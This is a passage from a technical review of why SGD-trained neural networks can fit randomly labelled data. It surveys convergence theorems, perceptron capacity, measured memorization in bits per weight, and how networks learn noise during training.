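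The proof shows that a local method doesn't get trapped in a wide enough network because there are no traps near the starting point. It doesn't rely on SGD being able to escape traps.

### How wide the networks must be

Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are "quite large" and may not apply in practice. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, wrote out the condition and found that the required width grows with the 24th power of the number of examples, n. They lowered the power to 8 for gradient descent and 17 for SGD. The last column of this table shows the value of the power of n, ignoring other factors, for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

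| Result | Network and method | Required width, up to constants and logarithms | Power of n alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two layers, gradient descent | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, gradient descent | kn²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, gradient descent | kn⁸L¹²/φ⁴ | 3.9 × 10³⁷ |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, SGD | kn¹⁷L¹²/(B⁴φ⁸) | 7.6 × 10⁷⁹ |

Here L is the number of hidden layers, k the number of outputs, φ the smallest distance between two inputs and B the batch size. The theorems leave out constant factors, so these numbers give only a rough scale. The smallest is still about 3 × 10²⁵ times the 512 units in the one-layer network used in the experiments.

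The condition in the entry for Du and colleagues is stricter than it looks, because λ₀ also depends on the data. It can't exceed ½, and Zou and Gu prove only that it is at least of order φ/n². Substituting that lower bound for λ₀ raises the power in the condition from n⁶ to n¹⁴.

Later researchers greatly reduced the required width, often by assuming more about the network or the data. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) summarizes two of these results. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that gradient descent converges if the square root of the number of weights exceeds the number of examples. For CIFAR-10 this means 2.5 billion weights, or about a million hidden units in the one-layer design. Ji and Telgarsky needed a width that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of examples, but their proof uses a different loss and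 a property of two-layer networks that deep networks lack. *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) also proves that training can fit the data with mild overparameterization.

Bombari and colleagues proved that, for deep networks, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is large at the random starting weights once there are about n weights between the last two hidden layers, which takes only about √n units per layer. This is close to the minimum possible size, since a network generally needs about n weights to fit n arbitrary numbers. They also proved that gradient descent converges from suitably chosen starting weights.

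The square root of 50,000 is about 224, but this figure leaves out logarithmic factors. The condition on the weights contains the eighth power of log n, which is about 190 million for CIFAR-10. With no other constants, the condition would require about three million units per layer. The result also assumes that the inputs are drawn from a well-behaved distribution and that the activation functions are smooth, whereas most networks in the experiments used units with a kink at zero.

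Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, lowered the width to order log n for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs have so many dimensions that any two are almost uncorrelated. CIFAR-10 can't satisfy their conditions at that width. It has 50,000 training images, and the logarithm of 50,000 is about 11. A network with 2,352 inputs and 11 hidden units has only about 26,000 weights, too few to match 50,000 arbitrary numbers exactly.

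Recent theorems about standard deep networks still assume large widths. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, requires a width that grows polynomially with the number of layers, the number of examples and the input dimension. It studies performance on new data, so its result doesn't rule out fitting the training set with a smaller width.

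### Why some labels take longer

The theorem of Du and colleagues gives the same guarantee for all labels, so it can't explain why random ones take longer. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out how the training time depends on the labels. In a sufficiently wide two-layer network that starts with small weights, the error after k steps is approximately

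‖y − u(k)‖ ≈ √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)² )

where vᵢ is the i-th eigenvector of H∞, λᵢ is its eigenvalue, and vᵢ·y measures how much of that pattern the labels contain. Labels made up mainly of patterns with large eigenvalues are quick to learn.

In the two-example case, a step size of 0.5 multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.1 at each step if the labels agree, and by 0.9 if they are opposite. The error falls to 1% of its initial value in two steps if the labels agree, but takes 44 steps if they are opposite. A larger step size doesn't solve the problem, because above about 1.1 the error grows when the labels agree.

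Arora and colleagues tested the formula on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR. A few eigenvalues were large, and the rest fell off quickly. The true labels consisted mostly of the patterns with large eigenvalues, whereas the random labels were spread almost evenly over all the patterns. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, as the theory predicts.

They also constructed the worst possible labels, which follow the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and gradient descent was slow to fit them. The theorems guarantee that training eventually fits any labels, but this guarantee has limited practical meaning because someone who knows the tangent kernel can choose labels that take far longer to fit than random ones. Experiments with random labels would hardly ever include such a case.

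Arora and colleagues describe the original random-label runs as "much slower" than those with true labels, while Zhang and colleagues reported a slowdown of only a small constant factor. The two descriptions are compatible because the slowdown depends on the data, the network and the accuracy required. Classification accuracy is also a less strict measure than the squared loss used in the theory, because an image can count as correct before the slowest-shrinking parts of its error have disappeared.

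Labels that are slow to fit also require the weights to move further. Arora and colleagues show that the weights move at most about √(yᵀH⁻¹y) from their starting values. In the two-example case, this bound is 1.05 for agreeing labels and 3.16 for opposite ones. They use the same quantity to bound the error on new data. On MNIST and CIFAR, this error bound rose as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones.

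### Fitting a small network can be intractable

Fitting can be extremely hard if nothing restricts the data or the size of the network. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, from about thirty years earlier, that learning a neural network is NP-complete, and they mention several stronger results since then. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, in this case by running the network with the proposed weights on the training examples. But nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

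This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which concern much larger networks. A small network can fit some labellings but not others, and finding out which may require trying a vast number of combinations. A two-layer network with one hidden unit per example can fit any labels if the inputs are distinct, and the 2n + d construction finds a fit by sorting the inputs and solving the equations in order. For 50,000 examples, solving them takes about 1.25 billion multiplications, a small job for a modern computer. Extra width therefore removes the difficult part of the problem before gradient descent begins.

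SGD's success at fitting random labels with a wide network is therefore not evidence that it can solve intractable problems. The hardness result also doesn't show that SGD must fail on small networks in practice, because it concerns only the worst case, and random labels on ordinary images could be much easier.

### Narrower networks and changing kernels

Like the required widths, the guaranteed training times are far larger than those used in practice. Du and colleagues require a step size of order λ₀/n². Even if λ₀ has its highest possible value of ½ and all hidden constants are one, training on 50,000 examples is guaranteed to reduce the error to 1% of its starting value only after about 180 billion passes through the data. Networks in the experiments fitted random labels in a tiny fraction of that time. The theorems give sufficient conditions for success, but training evidently also succeeds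 well outside them.

The larger gap between these proofs and real networks is in how much the tangent kernel changes during training. In most of the proofs, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the kernel hardly changes, which researchers call lazy training. The network then behaves almost exactly like a linear model, and training it is almost the same as solving the linear systems described above. Real networks are narrower, and their kernels change as they learn. Du and colleagues saw this start to happen when they trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random points with random labels. In narrower networks, more hidden units switched on or off, the weights moved further from their starting values, and the loss fell more slowly.

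If the kernel changes substantially, its smallest eigenvalue at the start no longer determines how fast the error shrinks. The eigenvalue could fall towards zero and stall training, or grow and speed training up. The lazy-training proofs rule out both by assuming the network is wide, so they can't explain why narrower networks also succeed.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that practical training often leaves the region their theorems cover, but they found signs that the loss is still easy to reduce outside it. They trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and plotted the loss around the current weights at six points between epochs 5 and 160. Each plot shows the loss along the gradient and along the direction in which it curves downwards most strongly. At every point, following the gradient was enough to lower the loss. They also made similar plots for noisy labels and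 for residual networks. Each plot covers only two directions out of millions, so this evidence supports the explanation for real networks but doesn't prove it.

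## Measurements of how much noise a network can fit

A perfect score on 50,000 random labels shows only that the network can fit at least that many. Experimenters have to add examples until training fails to find the most it can fit, and then compare that maximum with the size of the network.

Training can fail to fit a set of random labels even when some choice of weights would fit them. To claim that SGD is powerful is to claim that it can fit nearly as many random labels as the best weights could. Nobody knows that maximum for most networks, but mathematicians have calculated it for the simplest one.

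### The perceptron

A perceptron is a network with a single unit, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) defines its storage capacity as the largest number of random patterns for which suitable weights exist. When the weights can be any real numbers, the capacity is about two patterns per weight, a result that goes back to Thomas Cover in 1965 and Elizabeth Gardner in 1988. Bocchi, Negri and colleagues obtained the same value as a special case of a more general model in *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026), and simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed with their formula. A random label with two possible values carries one bit, so a perceptron can store up to two bits per weight.

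A perceptron with two weights separates points on a plane with a line through the origin. If there are four points, the line passes each of them twice as it makes a full turn, so the labelling changes eight times. The perceptron can therefore produce eight of the 16 possible labellings. Larger perceptrons can also produce exactly half of all labellings when there are twice as many examples as weights. As the number of examples per weight increases past two, the fraction of labellings a perceptron can produce falls from nearly all to almost none, and the drop is more abrupt for perceptrons with more weights.

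Weights that fit all the labels are easy to find here whenever they exist. Each example rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary, so the remaining weights form a single convex region. Standard methods for solving linear inequalities find a point in that region.

How much work the search takes depends on how close the number of examples is to the limit. Suppose there are P examples, each consisting of N independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Start with all N weights at zero and take one gradient step on all the examples together. With the usual loss functions, the new weights are proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The total on any one example, multiplied by that example's label, is then proportional to

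N + noise of typical size √(NP)

where N is the example's own contribution and the noise comes from all the others. The perceptron gets the example wrong only if the noise is negative and larger than N, and the chance of this depends on √(N/P).

Small Inception had about 33 weights per image in the CIFAR-10 experiments. After a single gradient step, a perceptron with 33 weights per example gets each example wrong with a probability of about five in a billion, so one step would almost certainly fit all 50,000. With one weight per example, the same step leaves 16% of the examples wrong. At two examples per weight, the most a perceptron can fit, it leaves 24% wrong, and fitting the rest requires a search for the right weights.

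This calculation doesn't apply directly to the 2016 networks, which had many layers and ten classes and trained on photographs that resemble one another. But it shows that fitting random labels perfectly can require almost no optimization or a great deal of it.

### Weights restricted to +1 and −1

Finding weights that fit the patterns becomes a serious obstacle when each weight of the perceptron must be either +1 or −1. Such a perceptron with N weights has 2ᴺ settings and can hold at most N bits, so its capacity can't exceed one pattern per weight. Krauth and Mézard conjectured in 1989 that the capacity is about 0.833 patterns per weight. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) reports that Ding and Sun proved this value as a lower bound in 2019, and it proves an upper bound of 0.847.

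*Binary perceptron computational gap* (2025) puts the limit of the best efficient algorithms at about 0.75 to 0.77 patterns per weight. For a perceptron with 10,000 weights, solutions should exist for up to about 8,300 patterns, but these algorithms reach only 7,500 to 7,700. Trying every setting of the weights would find solutions beyond that limit, but even 100 weights have about 10³⁰ settings.

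*Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) describes the usual explanation that solutions tend to lie far apart, so an algorithm that improves its answer by changing a few weights at a time has no path to one. It also cautions that better algorithms might still close the gap. Researchers have also not located the limit of efficient search for a symmetric variant, which tests only the size of the weighted total, not its sign. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) still calls this "an extraordinary challenge".

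The binary perceptron shows that fits to random labels can exist without any known practical method of finding them. So when training a larger network fails beyond some number of randomly labeled examples, that number may be a limit of the search rather than of the network's capacity. The binary perceptron isn't itself an example of SGD failing, because SGD works by small changes and can't be applied directly to weights that have only two values.

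### Adding images until training fails

The most direct measurements on ordinary networks come from Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* They measured effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of examples that a given network and training procedure fit perfectly. They first trained a network on a small random sample. Each time it reached 100% training accuracy, they restarted it from new random weights with a larger sample, until it failed. After a failure they tried three more random seeds, in case the first had been unlucky. Accepting 98% accuracy instead of 100% made little difference to the results.

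Stopping too early would make any network look limited, so they required three signs that training had reached a minimum of the loss:

- The gradient over all the training examples had to fall below a threshold, which they set by hand for each type of network.
- The average loss had to go ten epochs in a row without decreasing.
- The loss could not curve noticeably downwards in any direction. They checked this with the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, and rejected any value below −0.01.

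The check on curvature matters because the gradient is also zero at a saddle point. The loss there rises in some directions and falls in others, so a network stuck at one could still improve. The ten-epoch rule would be weak on its own because the loss can stay flat for much longer before it falls, as it did for about 3,000 epochs in Anagnostidis and colleagues' experiments with strong augmentation. The other two checks guard against this, but their thresholds are matters of judgement. None of the three checks can distinguish a local minimum from a global one.

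Networks with many weights can fit all of CIFAR-10, so measuring their limits takes a larger dataset. The researchers used an image generator to make ImageNet-20MS, a set of 20 million 128-by-128-pixel images in ten classes. They trained without data augmentation or weight decay, and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each setup.

The networks fitted far fewer randomly labelled images than they had weights, and the number they fitted grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Convolutional networks fitted more of these images per weight than MLPs or vision transformers did, although the advantage of convolution is usually attributed to its suitability for real photographs.

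With true labels, convolutional networks fitted more images than they had weights, but MLPs did not. A network that has learned to recognize a class can label many images correctly without storing each one, so the number of true labels it fits depends on both how well it generalizes and how well the optimizer works. Random labels remove most of the help from generalization. Both kinds of network also fitted more images of Gaussian noise than randomly labelled photographs. This supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that noise images are easier to tell apart, though the evidence from training times is mixed.

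Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues show most of their ratios of images fitted to weights only as curves, but they state one in the text. They stored each weight of a convolutional network in 8 bits instead of the usual 32 and gave the network four times as many weights, keeping its total size in bits the same. It fitted about one randomly labelled image for every four weights. With ten classes, each label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the network stored about 0.83 bits per weight.

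### Whether the network or the search gave out

These limits may look like failures of SGD, because the construction by Zhang and colleagues needs only 2n + d weights to fit n images of d numbers each. An image in ImageNet-20MS has 49,152 numbers, so with a million weights the construction could fit about 475,000 images, or nearly one for every two weights.

However, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues didn't train the network in this construction. Its hidden units all share one list of input weights, so each extra unit adds only two weights. In an ordinary two-layer MLP for the same images, each hidden unit has its own 49,152 input weights, so a million weights are enough for only about 20 units, and the theorem guarantees a fit for only that many images. The MLP can probably fit many more, but nobody has shown that it could match the construction, so the shortfall doesn't prove that SGD missed existing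 solutions.

Other evidence also suggests that ordinary training uses weights inefficiently. In one experiment, training could move a convolutional network's weights only within a random subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full set of weights. The network fitted considerably more random labels per trainable parameter than it did with ordinary training. The restriction changes both what is trainable and the path of the search, so the experiment can't settle which of the two is responsible.

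The comparison of optimizers says more about SGD itself. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using five methods:

- SGD
- full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images for every step
- Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight
- AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay differently
- Shampoo, which also adjusts its steps for the estimated curvature of the loss.

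On the true labels, SGD fitted more images than full-batch gradient descent and about as many as Shampoo. SGD and Shampoo lost this advantage on random labels, the task that people cite as proof of SGD's power. The authors suggest that both methods fit more true labels because they find solutions that generalize better. If so, their advantage comes from the kind of solution they find, not from a greater ability to reduce the loss. All five methods use gradients, so the comparison doesn't show how a search without gradients would do.

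Limited storage capacity alone can't explain why the networks stopped fitting random labels when they did. When the researchers merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer groups, the networks fitted fewer random labels, even though each label contained less information (one bit with two classes, compared with about 6.6 bits with 100). With few classes, the networks must therefore have stopped well before they ran out of capacity. The researchers suggest that fewer classes force the network to give more dissimilar images the same label, which conflicts with its tendency to group images by appearance.

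### Bits stored by language models

Counting examples makes it hard to compare tasks, because some examples contain much more information than others. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, counted bits instead. They trained small transformers with the GPT-2 design, which predict each token of a sequence from the tokens before it. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but here they drew every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 carries 704. No token helps to predict another, so a network can do better than chance only by memorizing.

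The measure of memorization is the number of bits the network saves in recording the data set. Recording a token takes 11 bits without the network and −log₂ p bits with it, where p is the probability the network gives the correct token. A probability of one half leaves one bit to record and so saves ten, while a probability of 1 in 2,048 saves nothing. The total saving over the data set is the amount the network has stored.

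The networks in the paper's main table of capacities had between about 80,000 and seven million weights. Morris and colleagues trained each network for a million steps with Adam, on batches of 2,048 sequences. They repeated this for data sets of different sizes, with five random seeds for each. The networks memorized small data sets completely. On larger ones, the total number of stored bits levelled off, and they took the highest total as the network's capacity. They summarize capacity as about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average over the networks in the table is 3.51, with values from 2.86 to 3.94.

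The largest network in the table, with eight layers and 6.86 million weights, stored 25.1 million bits. At 704 bits per sequence, that is about 35,700 sequences and 2.3 million tokens, or one random token for every three weights.

A separate test checked that the limit is on the number of bits rather than the number of sequences. The researchers trained a network with about 670,000 weights on 4,096 sequences and varied only their length. At 32 tokens per sequence, the data contained 1.44 million bits and the network stored nearly all of them. At 256 tokens, the data contained 11.5 million bits and the network stored only 2.44 million, close to the total expected at 3.6 bits per weight.

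The figure is far below the 16 bits that each weight took up in the main experiments. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data.

Morris and colleagues call their capacity estimates lower bounds because gradient descent may not find the best weights. In one set of their training curves, networks trained on four and eight million sequences had stored only about 80% and 55% as much as those trained on smaller data sets. Morris and colleagues expect that more training would have closed the gap, since in a million steps a network sees each of eight million sequences only about 256 times. The plateau for smaller data sets is better evidence of a limit, because the total amount stored hardly changed over a wide range of sizes. But a plateau doesn't show whether better weights exist.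 An algorithm for the binary perceptron that always stopped at 0.77 patterns per weight would also produce a plateau, even though weights that store more patterns exist.

### Lower figures under other training conditions

A similar measurement gave a much lower value. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and learns to handle new data only much later. To measure how much their networks could memorize, they trained them on random labels. Each input was four random tokens, and each label was one random token, which holds about 6.85 bits. The networks' capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per additional parameter.

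This is less than a quarter of the figure for the GPT-2 networks, but the conditions were much less favourable. The networks had only about 5,600 to 20,700 weights. Training used dropout of 0.2 and a strong weight decay of 1.0, both of which discourage memorization, and stopped after at most 5,000 epochs. Song and Ye describe their figure as what their networks stored, not as an upper bound for the design.

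Their study also measured how long memorization takes as a network fills up. If f is the number of bits in the random labels divided by the network's estimated capacity, the number of epochs needed to reach 99% training accuracy was approximately

T ≈ 12.1 e^(11.1f)

for values of f between 0.02 and 0.51. A task that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs by this formula. One that fills half takes about 3,100, or 85 times as long. Networks and data sets of different sizes fell roughly on the same curve, so the fraction of the capacity in use predicted training time better than either size alone.

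The formula is a fit to the data, not a law derived from theory. The fit leaves out the 1,076 of 4,400 runs that did not reach 99% accuracy in time, so the true increase is probably steeper. Accuracy was also measured with dropout on, and turning it off for the measurement shortens the times by a factor of two to 14. Even so, the pattern agrees with the perceptron calculation, in which the same gradient step that succeeds far from the limit fails close to it.

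The extra output layer that Becker and colleagues trained on random labels measures how much a network retains about individual images while it learns their true classes, which is slightly different from how much noise it can fit. The layer reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet with 100,000 possible labels, far above chance. It failed almost completely when attached to a network with untrained weights, or to the output of the first layer of a trained one. Most of the memorization therefore depended on training, and a simple output layer could access it only deeper in the network.

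The paper suggests that accuracy stopped at 70% because the network could not memorize the whole data set, but its tests point to the size of the output layer as another cause. Accuracy was higher when every image had its own label, which makes the output layer larger. Adding a hidden layer before the output layer also let the researchers recover many more labels from the same network. The 70% is therefore a lower bound on what the network retained about its training images, and it can't be converted into a capacity in bits per weight.

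### The 2016 experiments in bits

The random CIFAR-10 labels carry about 166,000 bits in total, so small Inception needed to store about 0.10 bits per weight. A random ImageNet label has 1,000 possible values and carries 9.97 bits, which makes 12.8 million bits for the 1,281,167 images. Inception V3 has about 24 million weights, so fitting every label would have required 0.53 bits per weight. It got 4.8% of the labels wrong, and subtracting the bits needed to record those errors and the assigned labels leaves about 0.49 bits per weight.

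The last two columns of this table compare these figures with the capacities that Morris and colleagues and Song and Ye measured.

| Task and network | Bits in the labels | Weights | Bits per weight | Share of 3.6 bits | Share of 0.785 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | 166,000 | 1.65 million | 0.10 | 3% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, one-layer MLP | 166,000 | 1.21 million | 0.14 | 4% | 17% |
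| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 12.8 million | 24 million | 0.53 | 15% | 68% |

The comparison is rough, because both capacities come from transformers that read random tokens. A convolutional network uses each weight at many places in an image, and the photographs it must distinguish can be very similar. The language models also trained with Adam for a million steps, whereas the 2016 networks used SGD and far fewer steps on CIFAR-10. The bits measured in the transformer studies depend on how confident the network is, while a classifier's answer counts as fully correct whenever the correct class ranks first. Since the number of classes affects how many random labels a network can fit, a capacity measured with 2,048 possible tokens may be too high for a task with ten classes.

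A comparison with the 8-bit convolutional network avoids some of these problems, because that network also trained on images in ten classes. If small Inception could fit one image for every four weights, as the 8-bit network did, it could have fitted about 410,000 randomly labelled images, eight times as many as it was given. The two networks still differ in design and precision, and the images came from different datasets.

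All three measures put the CIFAR-10 task at between 3% and 13% of small Inception's capacity, so fitting those labels perfectly is weak evidence that SGD can solve hard optimization problems. The ImageNet run came closer to the limit, perhaps much closer, and the network missed more labels in it than in any other run without regularizers. One possible explanation for the missing 4.8% is that the search slows as the network nears capacity. Another is that the training settings were not tuned.

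## Observations of how networks fit noise during training

Two networks can finish with the same training error after learning very different things. Researchers who follow training epoch by epoch can see which examples a network gets right first, how its layers change, and whether several networks arrive at the same answers. They can also see how much the success of SGD depends on the labels, the starting weights and the training settings.

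### Shared patterns usually come before noise

In an early comparison of real data and noise, Arpit and colleagues trained an MLP for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and many others wrong almost every time. With noise inputs, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. Real images with random labels fell in between, so some images were easier to fit than others even though their labels were arbitrary.

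When networks were trained on data with 20% to 80% random labels, their accuracy on held-out images peaked before their accuracy on the training labels became high, and then fell. The networks first learned the patterns that correctly labelled images share, then the individual false labels. The tangent kernel may explain this order, since errors that follow widely shared patterns shrink fastest.

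Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured this order more precisely in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained an MLP with about 670,000 weights on MNIST after replacing a fraction of the labels with wrong ones. The table below shows percentages averaged over ten runs. Its second and third columns cover only the mislabelled training images.

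| Wrong labels | True class predicted at epoch 5 | Wrong label predicted at epoch 200 | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 85.5 |
| 40 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 65.9 |
| 60 | 93.8 | 97.4 | 94.8 | 43.0 |
| 80 | 82.8 | 96.2 | 86.3 | 20.0 |

At epoch 5, the networks gave most mislabelled digits their true class, although training penalized them for it. They began to memorize the wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12 and reached the halfway point between epochs 18 and 23. Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, the true class was still the most common label for each digit, at 20% compared with about 9% for each wrong class. At epoch 5, these networks matched only 20% of their training labels, a poor score on the measure that training was meant to improve. Further training raised that figure to 96% but greatly reduced their accuracy on new digits.

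The same experiments show that training readily picks up a faint pattern. When every label was random but never the true class, the networks fitted 96% of the labels and then classified only 0.5% of test digits correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because they had learned which class to avoid. When the labels came from all ten classes, the networks fitted only 86% of them in the same 200 epochs. None of the main runs with wrong labels, which used Adam with a constant learning rate, reached 99.9% training accuracy, but some later runs with SGD did.

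### What memorization does to the fitted function

Arpit and colleagues used two measures to compare the functions that networks learn from real data and from noise. One is the share of held-out images whose predicted class a search could change by altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. This share grew during training and was higher for networks trained on noise, so those networks' class boundaries ran close to more of the images.

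The other measure is how much the training loss changes when one example changes slightly, including the effect of that change on all the earlier training steps. In a very small network trained on 1,000 shrunken images of digits, only a few examples had a large influence when the data were real, but nearly all did when the data were random. Changing one example has little effect when the network relies on patterns that many examples share, but the network can learn a memorized example only from that example.

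Arpit and colleagues found that dropout and the other regularizers ranked differently by how much they slowed the fitting of true labels and of random labels. The regularizers therefore do more than slow all training down, which helps to explain the results with dropout.

### Exceptions to the usual order

Networks sometimes start to fit noise before they learn the pattern. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They used half of the 12,769 possible sums for training and replaced some of the answers with wrong ones. In the first epochs, accuracy rose sooner on the wrong answers than on the correct ones. This happened with several optimizers, including SGD, although the difference in speed was not large.

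The pattern in this task is hard to find because sums that look similar have different answers, but this can't fully explain the early order. Liu and Lu saw the same order when they trained a three-layer network on MNIST. They used every training example for each step, whereas Baygorrea and Gomes, also on MNIST, used batches of 256 and saw the opposite order. Liu and Lu suggest that a wrong label can contribute more to the gradient than a correct one in full-batch training. The batch size may therefore influence what a network learns first, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

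The network still contained the rule for addition after fitting the noise. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating wave in each hidden unit's weights, and the reduced network answered new sums almost perfectly even when 80% of the training answers had been wrong. In the full network, the parts that stored the wrong answers outweighed the rule's effect on the output.

A network can keep improving on test data after it has memorized noise. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes networks that learned to tell cats from dogs while also fitting random labels on a separate set of cat and dog photographs. At the two larger of three network sizes, the deeper networks reached their lowest average test error only after they had fitted every random label.

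### What the layers learn from random labels

A network trained on random labels still learns something about the images, even though the labels contain no information about them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained networks on random labels, replaced the output layer, and continued training on different images. They compared this second stage with training from scratch under the same settings.

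Training a network on random labels first could speed up or slow down its later training. In one experiment, a VGG16 network trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs randomly assigned to five classes. It then learned 25,000 other photographs, with either true or random labels, faster than a new network did. In another experiment, which used 50 random classes, a different scale of starting weights and fewer epochs, training on random labels first slowed later training.

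Training tends to enlarge a network's weights, and their size changes the effect of each later step, so larger weights alone could have produced part of the benefit. For VGG16 and the simpler networks, each layer's weights were therefore scaled back to their original size before the second stage. Some of the benefit remained, and it was traced to the filters in the first layer.

A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours takes 27 numbers as input. In photographs these numbers tend to vary together because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so patches differ much more in overall brightness than in fine detail. The main directions in which patches vary are their principal components. Maennel and colleagues found that during training on random labels, the filters came to vary along these same directions.

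They proved that this must happen, on average over training runs, when the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The proof relies on symmetry. The random starting weights favour no direction and the random labels have no relation to the inputs, so training can treat two directions differently only if the inputs vary more along one than the other. The proof doesn't determine how strongly the filters will use each direction. In experiments, the filters' variation along a direction increased with the inputs' variation along it, but decreased for the directions in which the inputs varied most.

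To test whether this alignment caused the faster training, the researchers drew new filters at random with the same pattern of variation as the trained ones. In a small convolutional network, these filters gave almost all the benefit of training on random labels. They then calculated filters for three layers from the images alone. After 100 steps on true labels, a network that started from these filters reached 41% training accuracy, compared with 31% for one that started from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 68% and 58%.

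The harm came from later layers. Many of their hidden units stopped responding to almost all images as soon as the second stage began, which left the network with less usable capacity. Making a layer wider reduced the problem. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that the inner layers also used many more independent directions with random labels than with true ones.

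Across more than 3,000 trained networks, Maennel and colleagues found that training first on random labels often sped up later training and rarely slowed it. Larger weights may account for some of these cases. In one set of ImageNet experiments, only the ResNet18 networks benefited, and Maennel and colleagues had not shrunk back those networks' weights as they had for the others. Even so, the experiments show that the time SGD needs to fit a set of random labels depends on the starting weights. A network can fit the same labels faster from weights that suit the images, with no change to the training algorithm.

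### Twenty networks that agree only on the training images

A fixed list of random labels determines a perfectly fitted network's predictions on the training images, but not on any other image. To test what networks do on other images, Attri and Guth trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with random labels and 20 with random pixels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

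The test needs a measure that separates disagreement from uncertainty. For M networks, where pₘ is the list of class probabilities that network m gives for an image, p̄ is the average of these lists, and H is entropy, Attri and Guth used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

Suppose one network is certain that an image shows a cat, and another is certain that it shows a dog. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is split evenly between the two classes and has an entropy of one bit, so the divergence is one bit. If both networks instead give each class a probability of one half, they are unsure but agree. Both predictions and their average then have an entropy of one bit, so the divergence is zero.

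With true labels, disagreement between networks stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the 20 networks' predictions on the training images diverged for a while and then agreed almost perfectly. On test images, these networks grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Networks trained on random pixels disagreed about new noise images almost as much as if each had picked a class independently. The random-label networks disagreed slightly less than that, so their predictions still had a little in common.

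Gu and Tresp (2019) had earlier found similar evidence in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*. They generated images that one trained network strongly assigned to a given class, then tested other networks on them. Networks trained on true labels classified the images similarly even when their designs differed, while networks trained on random labels classified them differently even when only their starting weights differed. The training curves of ten runs were also very similar with true labels but clearly different with random ones.

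Researchers disagree about whether networks memorize random labels in the same order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks learn real images in nearly the same order but memorize shuffled labels in different orders. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) also reports agreement between networks trained on random labels, and explicitly disputes the earlier result. Attri and Guth measured what the networks do on new images, which neither finding settles.

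All 20 networks trained on random labels came close to the lowest possible loss, and their starting weights largely determined how they classified new images. With true labels, the networks could have differed just as much on new images, but training led them to similar answers.

### Width, data size and training time

Attri and Guth also measured how wide a network must be to fit a given number of images. They trained networks of eight widths, from one sixteenth to eight times that of a small base design, on five sets of CIFAR-10 images ranging in size from 3,125 to 50,000. Each run ended when the network fitted every training image or after 100 epochs.

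They repeated every run with two sets of training settings, for 240 runs in all. The fixed settings used batches of 108 and a learning rate of 0.01 throughout. The scaled settings increased both in proportion to the number of images, up to batches of 1,728 and a learning rate of 0.16, so that every epoch had about 29 steps.

The width needed grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4, so doubling the images requires a network about 1.3 times as wide.

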